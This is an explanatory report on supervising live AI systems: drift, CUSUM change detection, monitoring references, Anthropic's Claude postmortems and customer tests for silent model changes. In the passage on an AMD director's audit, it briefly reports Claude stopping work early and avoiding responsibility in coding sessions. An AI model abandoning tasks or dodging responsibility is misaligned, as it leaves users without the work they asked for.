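# How operators supervise live AI systems: silent changes, drift, and when to step in

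## What operators watch and how a change is detected

A live AI system is one that people are using now, such as a chat service, a bank's fraud filter, or an alert on a hospital ward. It seldom stays the same after release. Its developer retrains the model or moves it to different hardware, engineers rewrite the instructions sent with every request, and users ask questions nobody tested. Operators supervise the system by noticing these changes, judging whether they matter, and acting while it can still help.

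Ordinary software monitoring checks for crashes, slow responses and error codes, which are only part of what operators need to watch. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describes AI systems that stay available and return valid-looking responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety declines. A silent change is one that raises no error and that nobody announces to the people relying on the system.

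### The operator, the system state and the behaviour

The operator is the person or organisation that runs a live AI system and can change, pause or stop it. Often this is the developer, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A bank that rents another company's model for its website assistant is also an operator, but it controls less. The bank writes the assistant's instructions, chooses its settings and decides which customer records it may open. It can't control the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs), and it may never learn that the developer has changed them. If the answers get worse, the bank can switch the assistant off, but only the developer can repair the model.

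A system's state is everything that determines its behaviour at a given moment: the weights, prompts, settings, stored memory, permissions, connected software, and the routing that sends each request to one version of the model or another. Its behaviour is what it does with the requests it receives. Either can change without the other. An engineer at the bank might shorten the assistant's standing instructions to save money, which changes the state, and then find no change in behaviour in a test on 5,000 customer questions. The bank might also launch a new mortgage in a month when nobody touches the assistant. Customers ask about it, and an assistant that used to decline one question in fifty now declines one in ten, although its state is the same. An operator who watches only the log of edits and deployments would miss this change, because the log would be empty for that month.

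One way to tell these situations apart is to send the system the same questions every day. Because the questions stay constant, a lasting difference in the answers suggests a change of state. A single odd answer is weak evidence because chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the operator has to compare rates over many answers.

A different output for the same input can help operators detect a change, but it can also cause problems for users. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses professionals, such as clinicians, who get a new output for an old input and cannot find out why. Over months of use, a clinician learns when to trust the system and how to read its warnings, but an update may make that knowledge out of date. The explanation may be missing because nobody recorded the change, or it may be in technical documents that the clinician has no time to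 open during acute care. Even when the explanation is at hand, it may be too technical to help.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose that operators track several measures of how well a system functions and tell users when one of them passes a threshold, set where the change would affect users' reliance on the system. They reject announcing every change, because users would be overwhelmed by notices that mostly do not concern them. They also reject saying nothing, and they reject freezing updates, because a frozen model gradually becomes less suited to a changing world. Their argument is conceptual, with a medical example for illustration, and setting the threshold remains the hard part. But I think they correctly identify the problem, which is that operators have to choose which changes count.

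### Sudden change, gradual drift and change of use

When the error rate jumps suddenly, say at three in the afternoon, the operator can usually find a deployment, an edited setting or a supplier's update in a log from just before. Gradual drift can't be traced to a single day. For example, as fraudsters alter their methods, a filter trained on last year's fraud catches a little less each month.

Research on drift sorts it by what moves. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review that by coincidence also covers 94 studies, use three terms, which a model for predicting loan defaults can illustrate:

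- Feature drift is a change in the inputs, for instance when more young people apply for loans.
- Prediction drift is a change in the outputs, as when the model begins to refuse a larger share of applicants.
- Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. Interest rates rise, and applicants with the same income and the same debts now default more often.

The lender can measure feature drift and prediction drift the same day, since it holds both the applications and the model's outputs. It can't measure concept drift until it knows who defaulted, which takes months or years. Leest and colleagues write that shifts in inputs and outputs may be harmless, while concept drift usually damages performance. Yet Naveed and colleagues found that only two of their 94 sources monitor concept drift. Operators mostly watch what they can see early. This is reasonable, but stable inputs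 are poor evidence that the model's answers are still right.

Leest and colleagues also separate natural drift, which comes from changes in the world, from unnatural drift, which comes from broken data, such as a renamed column, missing values, or a pipeline that has stopped refreshing. The two can look identical on a chart, but retraining is the right response to a changed market and the wrong one to corrupted data, because it builds the corruption into the model.

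A change in how people use a system may not affect any of these statistics. For example, a clinic might use a tool to summarise consultations for the doctors who held them, then start sending the summaries to patients. The tool makes as many mistakes as before, but patients cannot correct them from memory as the doctors could. Such changes usually have social causes, such as time pressure or a manager's target, and the operator will learn of them by asking people what they do with the output.

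### Three delays

An episode has four key moments. Onset is when the change begins, recognition is when the operator accepts that something has changed, decision is when somebody with authority settles what to do, and effect is when the remedy has fully reached the running system. The detection delay runs from onset to recognition, the decision delay from recognition to decision, and the execution delay from decision to full effect. An alarm alone does not count as recognition, so if one sounds at two in the morning and nobody reads it until nine, those seven hours are part of the detection delay.

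A hypothetical service handles 50,000 requests an hour when a fault starts to spoil 2% of its responses, or 1,000 an hour. The operator needs 12 hours to recognise the fault, 6 to decide on a remedy and 24 to put it into full effect. The fault therefore lasts 42 hours and spoils 42,000 responses.

If the operator bought better monitoring and halved the detection delay, it would save 6 hours and prevent 6,000 bad responses, only 14% of the total. Halving the decision delay would prevent 3,000, or 7%. Halving the execution delay would prevent 12,000, or 29%, and would require spending on deployment tools rather than a new monitor.

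These percentages depend on the assumption that the fault does equal harm every hour until the remedy is complete. If the remedy instead reaches the servers at an even pace over the 24 hours, that phase produces 12,000 bad responses, the total drops to 30,000, and halving the detection delay reduces that total by 20%. Some faults don't cause harm at an hourly rate. An agent with access to a company's files can delete them with one command, and a remedy that arrives the next day is too late to save them.

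The delays also affect each other. An operator who insists on earlier alarms gets them on weaker evidence, and somebody then has to check whether the alarm is real before anyone will agree to switch off a popular service. Part of the time saved in detection is therefore lost in deciding what to do. Agreeing in advance on a rule for when to stop can keep that loss small.

### How CUSUM detects a change

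The statistics of detection delay began in factories. In 1931 Walter Shewhart published his control charts, on which an inspector plots each measurement and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. The method works well for large, abrupt faults but badly for small ones, because the inspector checks each measurement without considering earlier ones. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the evidence from successive measurements and remains a standard tool.

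The invented service can show how it works. Before the fault, 2% of its answers are wrong. The fault spoils another 2%, so the error rate becomes 4%. The operator draws answers at random and has each one graded right or wrong. CUSUM then goes through the grades in order:

1. Start a running sum at zero.
2. For each graded answer, work out how much more probable that grade would be at a 4% error rate than at a 2% error rate, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. This is the log-likelihood ratio. A wrong answer is twice as probable at 4%, so it scores ln(0.04/0.02), or +0.693. A right answer is slightly less probable at 4%, so it scores ln(0.96/0.98), or −0.0206.
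3. Add the score to the running sum. If the result is below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, *h*.

In symbols, with *W* for the running sum and *x* for the latest grade:

*W*(new) = max(0, *W*(old) + ln[*P*₁(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*)])

Here *P*₀ is the distribution of grades before the change and *P*₁ the distribution after it.

Each wrong answer adds 0.693 to the sum and each right answer subtracts 0.0206, so one wrong answer offsets about 34 right ones. At a 2% error rate, a wrong answer comes every 50 answers on average, and the right answers in between usually bring the sum back to zero. At 4%, a wrong answer comes every 25 answers on average, so the sum rises by about 0.2 every 25 answers (0.693 minus 24 times 0.0206).

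The reset at zero stops a long good record from hiding a recent fault. Without it, the sum would fall by about 0.0063 per graded answer while the service ran well. After 100,000 graded answers it would be near −634, and a fault would then have to last for about 80,000 more graded answers before the sum returned to zero.

The speed of the climb has a name. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of *P*₁ from *P*₀ is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation when *P*₁ is the true distribution:

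*D*(*P*₁‖*P*₀) = Σ *P*₁(*x*) ln[*P*₁(*x*) / *P*₀(*x*)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For the service, it is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206, or about 0.0079 per graded answer. The sum rises by this amount on average with each graded answer, so the detection delay is approximately *h* divided by the divergence.

Operators choose the threshold, *h*, according to how many false alarms they will accept. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual choice, the natural logarithm of the average number of observations between false alarms. If an operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 graded samples, *h* is ln(100,000), or about 11.5, and the delay is about 1,450 samples. If the operator accepts only one per million, *h* rises by 2.3 and the delay rises by about 290 samples,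 or 20%. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, so these figures are estimates for a real monitor.

Grading 1,450 samples would take less than two minutes if the operator graded all 50,000 answers an hour. At 120 an hour, it takes 12 hours, which is the detection delay in the example above. At that pace, one false alarm per 100,000 samples means one about every five weeks. The stricter setting reduces this to one a year but adds two and a half hours to the delay. An operator with 200 such monitors would get almost six false alarms a day at the looser setting and about four a week at the stricter one.

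Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between quick detection and false alarms with a simulated signal. Its average shifts at the 500th observation by a tenth of its standard deviation, which is too little to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112. These figures come from a single run, so they are only an illustration. In *Quickest Change Detection*, Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) plot a shift of the same size with a different statistic and threshold, and detection takes around 500 observations.

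Page devised CUSUM by intuition and did not prove that it was the best possible method. Veeravalli and Banerjee recount the later proofs. Gary Lorden measured a method by its average delay in the worst case, over every possible moment of change and every possible run of data before it. He showed that CUSUM approaches the best achievable delay as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides then showed that it is exactly optimal by that measure. An operator who wants a much shorter delay at the same false-alarm rate therefore needs more observations per hour, or more evidence from each observation, since a cleverer formula would help little.

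Better evidence can greatly shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies CUSUM within a single language-model answer to find the word fragment (token) at which the model begins to make things up. It uses 33 measurements per token, and the estimated divergence is about 3.5, some 440 times that of the graded answers above. Allowing one false alarm per 100,000 tokens, the same division gives a delay of three or four tokens. The estimate rests on a simplified statistical model of the measurements, and the formula is rough for so few observations, but these limitations are far too small to explain the difference from the 1,450 samples needed with graded answers.

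Halving the size of a change makes it take roughly four times as long to detect. If the fault raised the error rate to 3% rather than 4%, a CUSUM tuned to that smaller rise would need about 5,200 samples, or 43 hours at 120 samples an hour. A fault that affects only a small part of the traffic can therefore go unnoticed, because it barely changes the overall average.

The proofs assume that the operator knows both distributions and that the observations are independent of each other. Operators of AI systems can count on neither. They can estimate the error rate before a change, but they must guess the rate after it. With the scores above, the sum climbs on average only when the true error rate exceeds about 2.9%. If a fault raises the rate from 2% to 2.5%, the sum still tends to fall back to zero, and an alarm comes only by chance. The operator has in effect chosen to ignore faults this small,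 perhaps without noticing. Errors in live traffic also come in clusters rather than independently, because many people ask about the same news on the same day and traffic at night differs from traffic during working hours. Clusters push the sum up in bursts, so false alarms come more often than the formula predicts. Xie and colleagues list dependence between observations over time and changes that keep evolving among the main challenges for current research.

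### Fixed and moving references

Every monitor compares current measurements with a reference. In the CUSUM example, the reference was an assumed error rate of 2%. According to Naveed and colleagues, operators usually take their reference from either the model's training data or a snapshot of recent live data. If the operator keeps renewing the snapshot, the reference changes along with the system, and the monitor can miss slow drift.

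Consider a monitor that compares each week's accuracy with the week before and raises an alarm at a fall of one percentage point. Accuracy starts at 92% and drops by half a point a week. Leaving sampling noise aside, the two kinds of reference give these readings:

| Week | Accuracy | Fall since the previous week | Fall since the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 91.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
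| 2 | 91.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 3 | 90.5% | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 26 | 79.0% | 0.5 points | 13.0 points |

The week-on-week monitor raises no alarm for half a year while the system loses 13 points. A monitor that compares each week with week 0 reaches the limit at the end of the second week and clearly exceeds it in the third. With real data, noise would probably push the week-on-week loss over one point occasionally and trigger an alarm. An operator who investigated would find a loss of about a point, perhaps followed by a better week, and would have little reason to suspect a long decline.

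A moving reference still detects a sudden break and, unlike a fixed reference, adjusts when conditions change for ordinary reasons. Suppose the invented service gains a large group of new customers who ask harder questions, so that 4% is now the normal error rate even when the system is working properly. A CUSUM that still uses 2% as its reference will raise an alarm, reset to zero and raise another, about twice a day at 120 graded answers an hour, until somebody changes the reference. The people on duty will soon learn to dismiss the alarms. Leest and colleagues name this alert fatigue as one of three main difficulties that practitioners report, along with finding the cause of an alert and keeping track of scattered knowledge about each system.

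They give an example of investigating one such alert. A website uses a model to predict which customers will leave, and the logs show a sudden drop in page visits from younger users. The cause may be a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, in which case the operator should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the logs, in which case somebody must repair the pipeline. The drift statistic is the same in all three cases, so an engineer has to check the marketing calendar, the pipeline's error logs and market news to tell them apart. The time this takes is part of the decision delay.

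A fixed reference needs maintenance, which brings back some of the danger the reference was meant to remove. Each time an operator resets the reference to present performance, it accepts whatever has happened since the last reset. If an operator approves a thirteen-point drop over half a year in a routine update, the loss is the same as if no monitor had reported it. Naveed and colleagues recommend that operators check past data for relevance before using it to set thresholds, test the thresholds on a later period, and grade a sample of the cases that raised no alert to find out what the monitor misses. They add that an adjusted threshold does not show that the model behaves correctly, which only task outcomes or expert judgement can show.

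Many operators could sensibly use both a moving reference, to catch sudden breaks, and a fixed one that changes only when a named person gives a written reason. Replaying an old set of test questions also helps, because the questions stay the same when the customers change. If the service still gets 2% of the old questions wrong while its live error rate has risen to 4%, the new traffic is a more likely cause than a change in the service. However, old questions become outdated, and good results on them are little evidence that the service can handle questions about the mortgage the bank launched last month.

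The grader can drift as well. Operators of chat systems often have a second language model grade the answers, since people are slow and expensive. If the supplier updates that model, the grading standard may shift without anyone intending it, and the reference is then no longer fixed. Naveed and colleagues found weak evidence on how well such graders agree with users and experts, or on how reliable they remain as conditions change. Regularly giving the grader answers that people have already marked would at least expose the problem.

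### From the alert to a response

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: defining what to watch, observing, detecting, notifying, analysing and responding. Software does most of the detecting and sends the alerts. People still choose most of the measures and read logs after an alert to work out what happened. Of the three delays, automation has mainly shortened the detection delay. Some responses are also automatic, chiefly filters that block unacceptable outputs and programs that retrain a model, but these usually carry out an action chosen in advance, regardless of the cause.

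Finding the cause of a problem is the most commonly mentioned difficulty, appearing in 31 of the review's 94 sources. A bad answer may come from the data, the model, the servers or the application around them. The review divides a system into five layers, and none of the sources covers all five, though eight cover four. An operator who watches only the model's outputs can know that something is wrong without knowing where to fix it.

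It is also hard to say how well these monitors work. Of the 78 sources that present a method or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report an evaluation in live use. For generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images), 46 of the 50 sources are outside the academic literature, and 33 of those are the websites of monitoring tools. These counts describe what people publish and sell. Some large operators surely have better monitoring than they write about, while the tools' websites surely overstate how well some customers monitor their systems.

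Almost as many sources (30) report gaps in organisation and skills, such as alerts that neither of two teams takes responsibility for. A faster detector does not close these gaps. If the engineer on duty can read the alert but isn't authorised to take the service down, the decision delay includes the time it takes to reach someone who is.

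## Claude in 2025 and 2026: silent changes in a live service

Anthropic offers its language model Claude as a chat service, through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model), and in Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. It has twice published a postmortem, an engineering account of a failure, after users noticed a decline in quality that its own checks had missed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers server faults in August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026.

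| Change | Began | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 |
| Output corruption | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 |
| Compiler fault | August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both) | September 4 for the model Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | About 10 and 18 |
| Lower reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 |
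| Length limit | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 |

### Server faults in August and September 2025

On August 5, a routing error began sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers to short requests. At first, the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests.

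On August 29 engineers made a routine change to load balancing, the rules that spread requests across servers so that none is overloaded. Such a change is harmless if every server gives equally good answers, but this one sent more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The fault had become twenty times as common without any change to the model. Complaints jumped on August 29, but the engineers did not at first connect them with such an ordinary-looking change.

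The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too.

Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, roughly three weeks after the error began, and deployed a fix on September 4. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platform on September 16 and Amazon's Bedrock service on September 18, so the execution delay was about two weeks. The earliest entry in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, is from September 9, 35 days after onset. That entry describes the fault as resolved and gives September 4 as its end date, but by the postmortem's dates the rollout was not complete until a week after the entry.

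The output corruption came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The corruption affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. Of the three faults, this should be the easiest to catch automatically, because a simple program can check for characters in the wrong script. Anthropic has since added such a test to its deployment process.

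The compiler fault went back to at least December 2024, when engineers found that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable next token when the temperature, the setting for randomness, was zero. Some steps of the calculation ran at 16-bit precision, while the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) had converted others to 32-bit, so the steps could identify different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

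This exposed a different defect, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The workaround had masked the defect's symptom for eight months. The defect was still hard to pin down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. It then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

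### How a small share of traffic hides a fault

The CUSUM formula from the previous section shows how little a fault at 0.8% exposure moves an average. Anthropic has not published error rates, so the example keeps the invented ones: 2% in normal operation and 4% on the affected requests. If the fault reaches a share *e* of requests, the overall error rate is 2% + *e* × 2%. With the same threshold as before (*h* = 11.5), and a CUSUM tuned to each rise, the formula gives:

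| Share of requests affected | Overall error rate | Divergence per graded answer | Graded answers needed | Time at 120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4% | 0.0079 | 1,450 | 12 hours |
| 16% | 2.32% | 0.00025 | 46,000 | 16 days |
| 0.8% | 2.016% | 0.00000065 | 18 million | 17 years |

For small shifts, the divergence is close to (*e* × *d*)² / [2*p*(1 − *p*)], where *e* is the share of traffic affected, *p* is the normal error rate and *d* is the extra error rate on affected requests. Because *e* is squared, a fault that affects a twentieth of the traffic takes about 400 times as many samples to find as one of the same size that affects all of it. The figure for 0.8% is only a rough guide. A threshold of 11.5 is stricter than an operator needs for such a small shift, but a more lenient one would still require millions of graded answers. A monitor tuned to a 4% error rate would detect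 either of the smaller shifts only by chance.

Better sampling helps far more than a better threshold. If the operator sorts answers by server type and request length before grading them, the misrouted requests form a separate group, and 1,450 graded answers from that group are enough. But choosing the groups beforehand is difficult, because Anthropic serves several models on three kinds of chip through three platforms, and every extra group needs its own graded answers and adds false alarms.

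The average across all traffic didn't reflect what individual users experienced. A user whose conversation stuck to a wrong server got the fault at close to full strength, while other users saw nothing wrong. Anthropic therefore received accurate reports that contradicted each other.

### Changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

The 2026 changes were in the Claude Code software and its instructions. They left the API and the model weights alone.

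On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning generally improves the work but takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance sooner. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly weaker results with much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the new default in a dialog inside the product.

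This change was deliberate and announced, so it wasn't silent in this report's sense. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, Anthropic restored the higher default. Since the complaints came early, most of the 34 days were probably decision delay.

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26 engineers shipped an efficiency change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. By then the servers' stored copy of the conversation would have expired, and a shorter conversation would take less computation to load again.

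Because of a bug, the software also cleared the reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the most recent block. Claude continued with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing their stored copies, which Anthropic believes is why some subscribers used up their allowances unexpectedly fast.

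The length limit was one line in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so when Anthropic released it on April 16, it told the model to keep text between tool calls (actions such as reading a file) to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line internally for several weeks and found no harm. Engineers investigating the complaints removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

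Anthropic chose the length limit deliberately, as it did the lower effort setting, but the postmortem doesn't mention telling users about the limit. Anthropic had published benchmark results obtained with an older prompt, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who wanted users to be told when the prompt changed.

### Why the checks missed the faults

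Before a release in 2025, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and gave the new version to a small "canary" group. Anthropic writes that its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that makes an error halfway and then repairs it gets full marks on a coding test that grades only the finished program, although a user watching would notice the error.

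The postmortem doesn't separately explain why the canary releases failed to catch the problems, but two reasons seem likely. A canary group is small, so a fault in 0.8% of its requests produces very few bad answers. A canary also tests a new version at release, but the routing error became serious 24 days after it began, because of a change to the traffic.

Privacy rules slowed diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers could see that complaints were rising but often couldn't open the conversations they needed to reproduce a fault. Loosening the rules would weaken users' privacy, so reports that users choose to send with the conversation attached are especially valuable.

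In 2026 Anthropic's staff used Claude Code every day, but many of them had a different build from the public one. An internal experiment on the servers made the deletion bug hard to reproduce, and a separate change to how the tool displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public build. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, which a quick test is unlikely to include. It got through human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

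Afterwards the engineers ran their automated reviewer on the faulty code again. When given the related code repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers one bug, and the engineers already knew where it was.

The tests of the length limit failed because they covered too little. A 3% loss is also small compared with ordinary noise. For instance, a model that passes 70% of 500 freshly drawn questions will vary by about two points between runs from sampling alone. An operator who tests every line of a prompt needs large evaluations or many repeated runs, and must decide how much a small loss of quality matters.

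*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) separates failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a feasible measurement would have caught if it had been in place. Anthropic's cases mostly look like the second kind, since its engineers later built evaluations that could tell working versions from broken ones. Of the 36 verifiable public incidents that Bajaj collected, 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The percentage is a poor estimate for AI systems in general, because the sample is small, was assembled by one independent researcher, and can't include faults that nobody noticed.

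After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. In 2026 it could immediately confirm that its API and the servers behind it were unaffected, which suggests that its monitoring had improved there. The new problems arose in the product built on top of them. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the Claude Code prompt, have more staff use the public build, and gradually release any change that might reduce quality.

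### What users contributed

In both years users complained for weeks before Anthropic could say what was wrong. The first reports in August 2025 looked like ordinary complaints, and Anthropic investigated only when they persisted and grew in number. After users reported problems with Opus 3, engineers reversed the compiler change on that model too. In 2026 Anthropic credited the repairs to people who had used the feedback command or posted reproducible examples. The number of complaints could show that a problem existed, but engineers needed specific examples to find it.

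The delay angered some heavy users. Fortune (2026) reports that several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. A consultant pointed out to LeadDev that the postmortem appeared about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23.

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. Her audit covers 6,852 Claude Code session files from January 30 to April 1, 2026, with 234,760 tool calls. Ben Vanik, whom VibeCodeHQ names as her collaborator, posted a version of the text as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*. Claude did the analysis and wrote the text. The audit reports these changes:

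| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to a file not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 – 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The audit attributes the loss of quality to a reduction in the model's reasoning and links it to a setting that hid the reasoning text from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that this setting changes only the display, not how much the model reasons. The text began to disappear from the logs on March 5, a day after Anthropic lowered the default effort, so the timing of a decline that week would fit either change.

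The postmortem supports the audit only in part. Lower effort from March 4 fits the weaker work later that month, and the deletion bug fits the complaints of forgetfulness. But the postmortem lists no change before March 4, and most of the drop in files read per edit had happened by the week of February 16. The audit also estimates that the typical length of reasoning was already down by 67% in late February. In a personal blog post, *Claude Code's Feb–Mar 2026 Updates Quietly Broke Complex Engineering*, Zhang Yao points to a feature introduced on February 9 that lets the model decide how long to reason on each turn. The date fits, but that is weak evidence that the feature caused the decline. InfoQ says the symptoms in the audit align closely with Anthropic's three causes. That overstates the match, because the audit's logs end two weeks before one of those causes, the length limit, began.

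The users had also changed how they worked. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different tasks may need different amounts of reading, so the change in work could explain part of the fall in files read per edit. The audit also reports that a script that caught Claude stopping early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but this comparison is weak because the users wrote the script in response to those incidents. Files read per edit is still a useful measure. It takes almost no work to compute, and a customer who had tracked it weekly would have had a reason to investigate in February.

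### How a customer can test a hosted model

A firm that rents a model can send it fixed prompts and keep the answers as its own reference. To judge whether today's answers differ from the stored ones by more than chance, it can use a two-sample test based on random reshuffling:

1. Collect a set of answers on the first day and another set today, and calculate a distance between the two sets.
2. Mix all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times.
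3. Count how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the real one. This share is the *p*-value, and a very small one is evidence of a change.

Researchers differ mainly in what they measure. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the leading candidates. These numbers fluctuate even between identical requests, partly because a server processes each request in a batch with other people's. The test therefore compares averages. If *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* on the first day and *b*ᵢ the average today, the distance over *n* tokens is:

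*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

They tested this method on 290 altered versions of five open models. It scored 0.915 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while repeated exam questions scored 0.878. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with this method and $332 with the exam questions. The researchers then watched 189 live endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which a customer might expect to stay the same. None of the four providers they asked would confirm a change. Two did not reply, and two declined to give details. The method works only on endpoints that reveal log probabilities, which were 23% of those the researchers could reach.

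If a provider returns only text, a customer can look for changes to the model using prompts for which the two most probable next tokens are almost tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs. At temperature zero a model should always choose its most probable token, but on a border input tiny numerical differences make it choose sometimes one token and sometimes the other. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so one of the two answers stops appearing. If one token is clearly more probable than the rest, the same small change has no visible effect.

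The researchers use five border inputs with three draws each, because three draws from a single input with two equally likely tokens would agree by chance one time in four. If the inputs behave independently, all five agree by chance only about once in a thousand checks. The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these in its public changelog, which showed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model. To rule out brief disturbances, the researchers counted a change only if the new behaviour lasted at least four days, so a customer who followed their rule would wait that long for confirmation.

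The Stability Monitor of Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, uses whole short answers. Each check makes 800 requests with a fixed set of prompts and turns every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For two sets of vectors *X* and *Y*, the energy distance is:

2E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖

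E stands for the average, and *X*′ and *Y*′ are further draws from the same sets. The formula compares the average gap between the sets with the average gaps within them, and is zero when the two distributions match. The monitor adds up evidence over successive checks and keeps its reference fixed until it declares a change.

In controlled tests, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next hourly check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live services, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. Nothing suggests that the move made the answers worse.

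None of these tests would have helped Anthropic's customers much. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers, an hourly probe would have reached one about once every five days, and one odd reading in more than a hundred hardly changes an average. In March 2026, a test of the API would have correctly found no change while a customer's programmers struggled with Claude Code. To catch that kind of problem, a customer has to test the product its staff use, on tasks like theirs.

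*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that a firm test each update against its own written requirements. The firm groups its test prompts by risk and sets a separate minimum for each group, such as 95% of database programs passing their tests and every structured output being valid. If any group falls short, the firm reviews the update before adopting it. Separate groups prevent another form of dilution, in which a gain in one area hides a loss in another. However, the firm can refuse an update only if the provider still offers the old version. If the provider replaces the model at the same address, the firm can only adjust its prompts or switch to another model.

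Their small trial used 25 prompts and seven Claude models, with three to five runs per prompt. In one case, Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test, but the version it wrote the next day failed one. The researchers suspect a silent server change, but with so few runs, chance is just as plausible.

They also cite a well-known study of GPT-4 as an example of drift without a version change. In that study, the share of generated programs that ran directly fell from 52% in March 2023 to 10% in June. Chauvin and colleagues point out in their log-probability study that the 2023 study compared openly different versions. It is therefore early evidence that an update can break a customer's software, but it provides little evidence about unannounced updates.

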